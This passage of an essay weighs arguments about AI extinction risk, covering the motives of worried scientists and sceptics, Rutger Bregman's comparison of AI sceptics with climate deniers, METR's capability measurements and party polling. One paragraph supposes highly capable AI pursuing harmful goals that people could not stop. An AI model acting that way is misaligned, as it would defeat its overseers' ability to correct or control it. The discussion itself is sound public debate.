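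Alan Robock, the climate scientist who signed in 2023, had no obvious reason to promote a cause that competes with his own subject. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to members of Congress, the late Pope Francis, and Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at perhaps 15% while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. The politicians and the Pope aren't experts on AI, so their concern is mainly evidence that the fear has spread beyond people who profit from it.

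Scientists have other motives. They may enjoy attention or overestimate the importance of their own inventions. To debunk Hinton's fear, a critic would have to show that one of these caused it, and would still have to answer his arguments. Expert opinion remains divided, so the sincerity of these scientists doesn't prove them right, but it does mean that doubts about Altman's motives can't refute the case for concern.

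### What motivates the sceptics

People who dismiss the danger have motives too. Yann LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade while it spent billions of dollars on AI. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which could lose a great deal if governments restricted them. Researchers who study biased software compete with those who study the risk of extinction for grants and officials' attention. If a motive were enough to refute a belief, it would refute both the belief that the danger is real and the belief that it is imaginary.

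In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman instead accuses liberals of now treating AI the way conservatives treated climate change twenty years ago. Climate deniers first said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't responsible, then that the effects would be mild. Bregman sees the same retreat among left-wing critics of AI. They called chatbots "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and others, meaning that the systems only imitate language. When the systems passed difficult tests, the critics said that no serious business would use them, and when businesses did, they said that AI was a financial bubble.

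Bregman, who is on the left, has a good case on this point. He cites METR, a research group that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Anyone who expected progress to stop at imitation was wrong. To the objection that executives exaggerate for money, Bregman replies that academics with no shares in AI companies have also been moving their forecasts earlier.

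The comparison with climate change doesn't apply as easily to extinction. The rising line in Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* showed carbon dioxide, and it was alarming because physicists understood how carbon dioxide warms the planet. METR's line shows what AI can do, but the argument for catastrophe also requires showing that very capable systems would pursue harmful goals and that people couldn't stop them. Experts still disagree widely about this. A sceptic who was wrong about chatbots could be right about superintelligence. Much of Bregman's concern is about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and about owners of AI who no longer need other people's work or consent.

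Polls don't show that Democrats in general are in denial, so Bregman's description fits certain writers and academics better than it fits voters. In YouGov's 2025 poll, fewer Democrats than Republicans chose AI as a likely cause of extinction (12% to 18%), but people could choose only three causes, and 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. In the 2026 poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to feel scared about advances in AI (31% to 24%) and to expect its effects on society to be negative (51% to 41%). Rethink Priorities found that the parties differed much less over AI risk than over climate change.

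He thinks part of the problem is that many sceptics tried ChatGPT in 2023 and never went back. They would probably be more impressed by today's systems, but might not be more afraid of them. Palm and colleagues reviewed several studies in which people with more experience or knowledge of AI were more positive about it, including a series in Germany where those who knew more saw lower risks and greater benefits. Those studies mostly concerned everyday uses of AI, and a person can find a chatbot very helpful at work without learning anything about whether a superintelligence would be safe.
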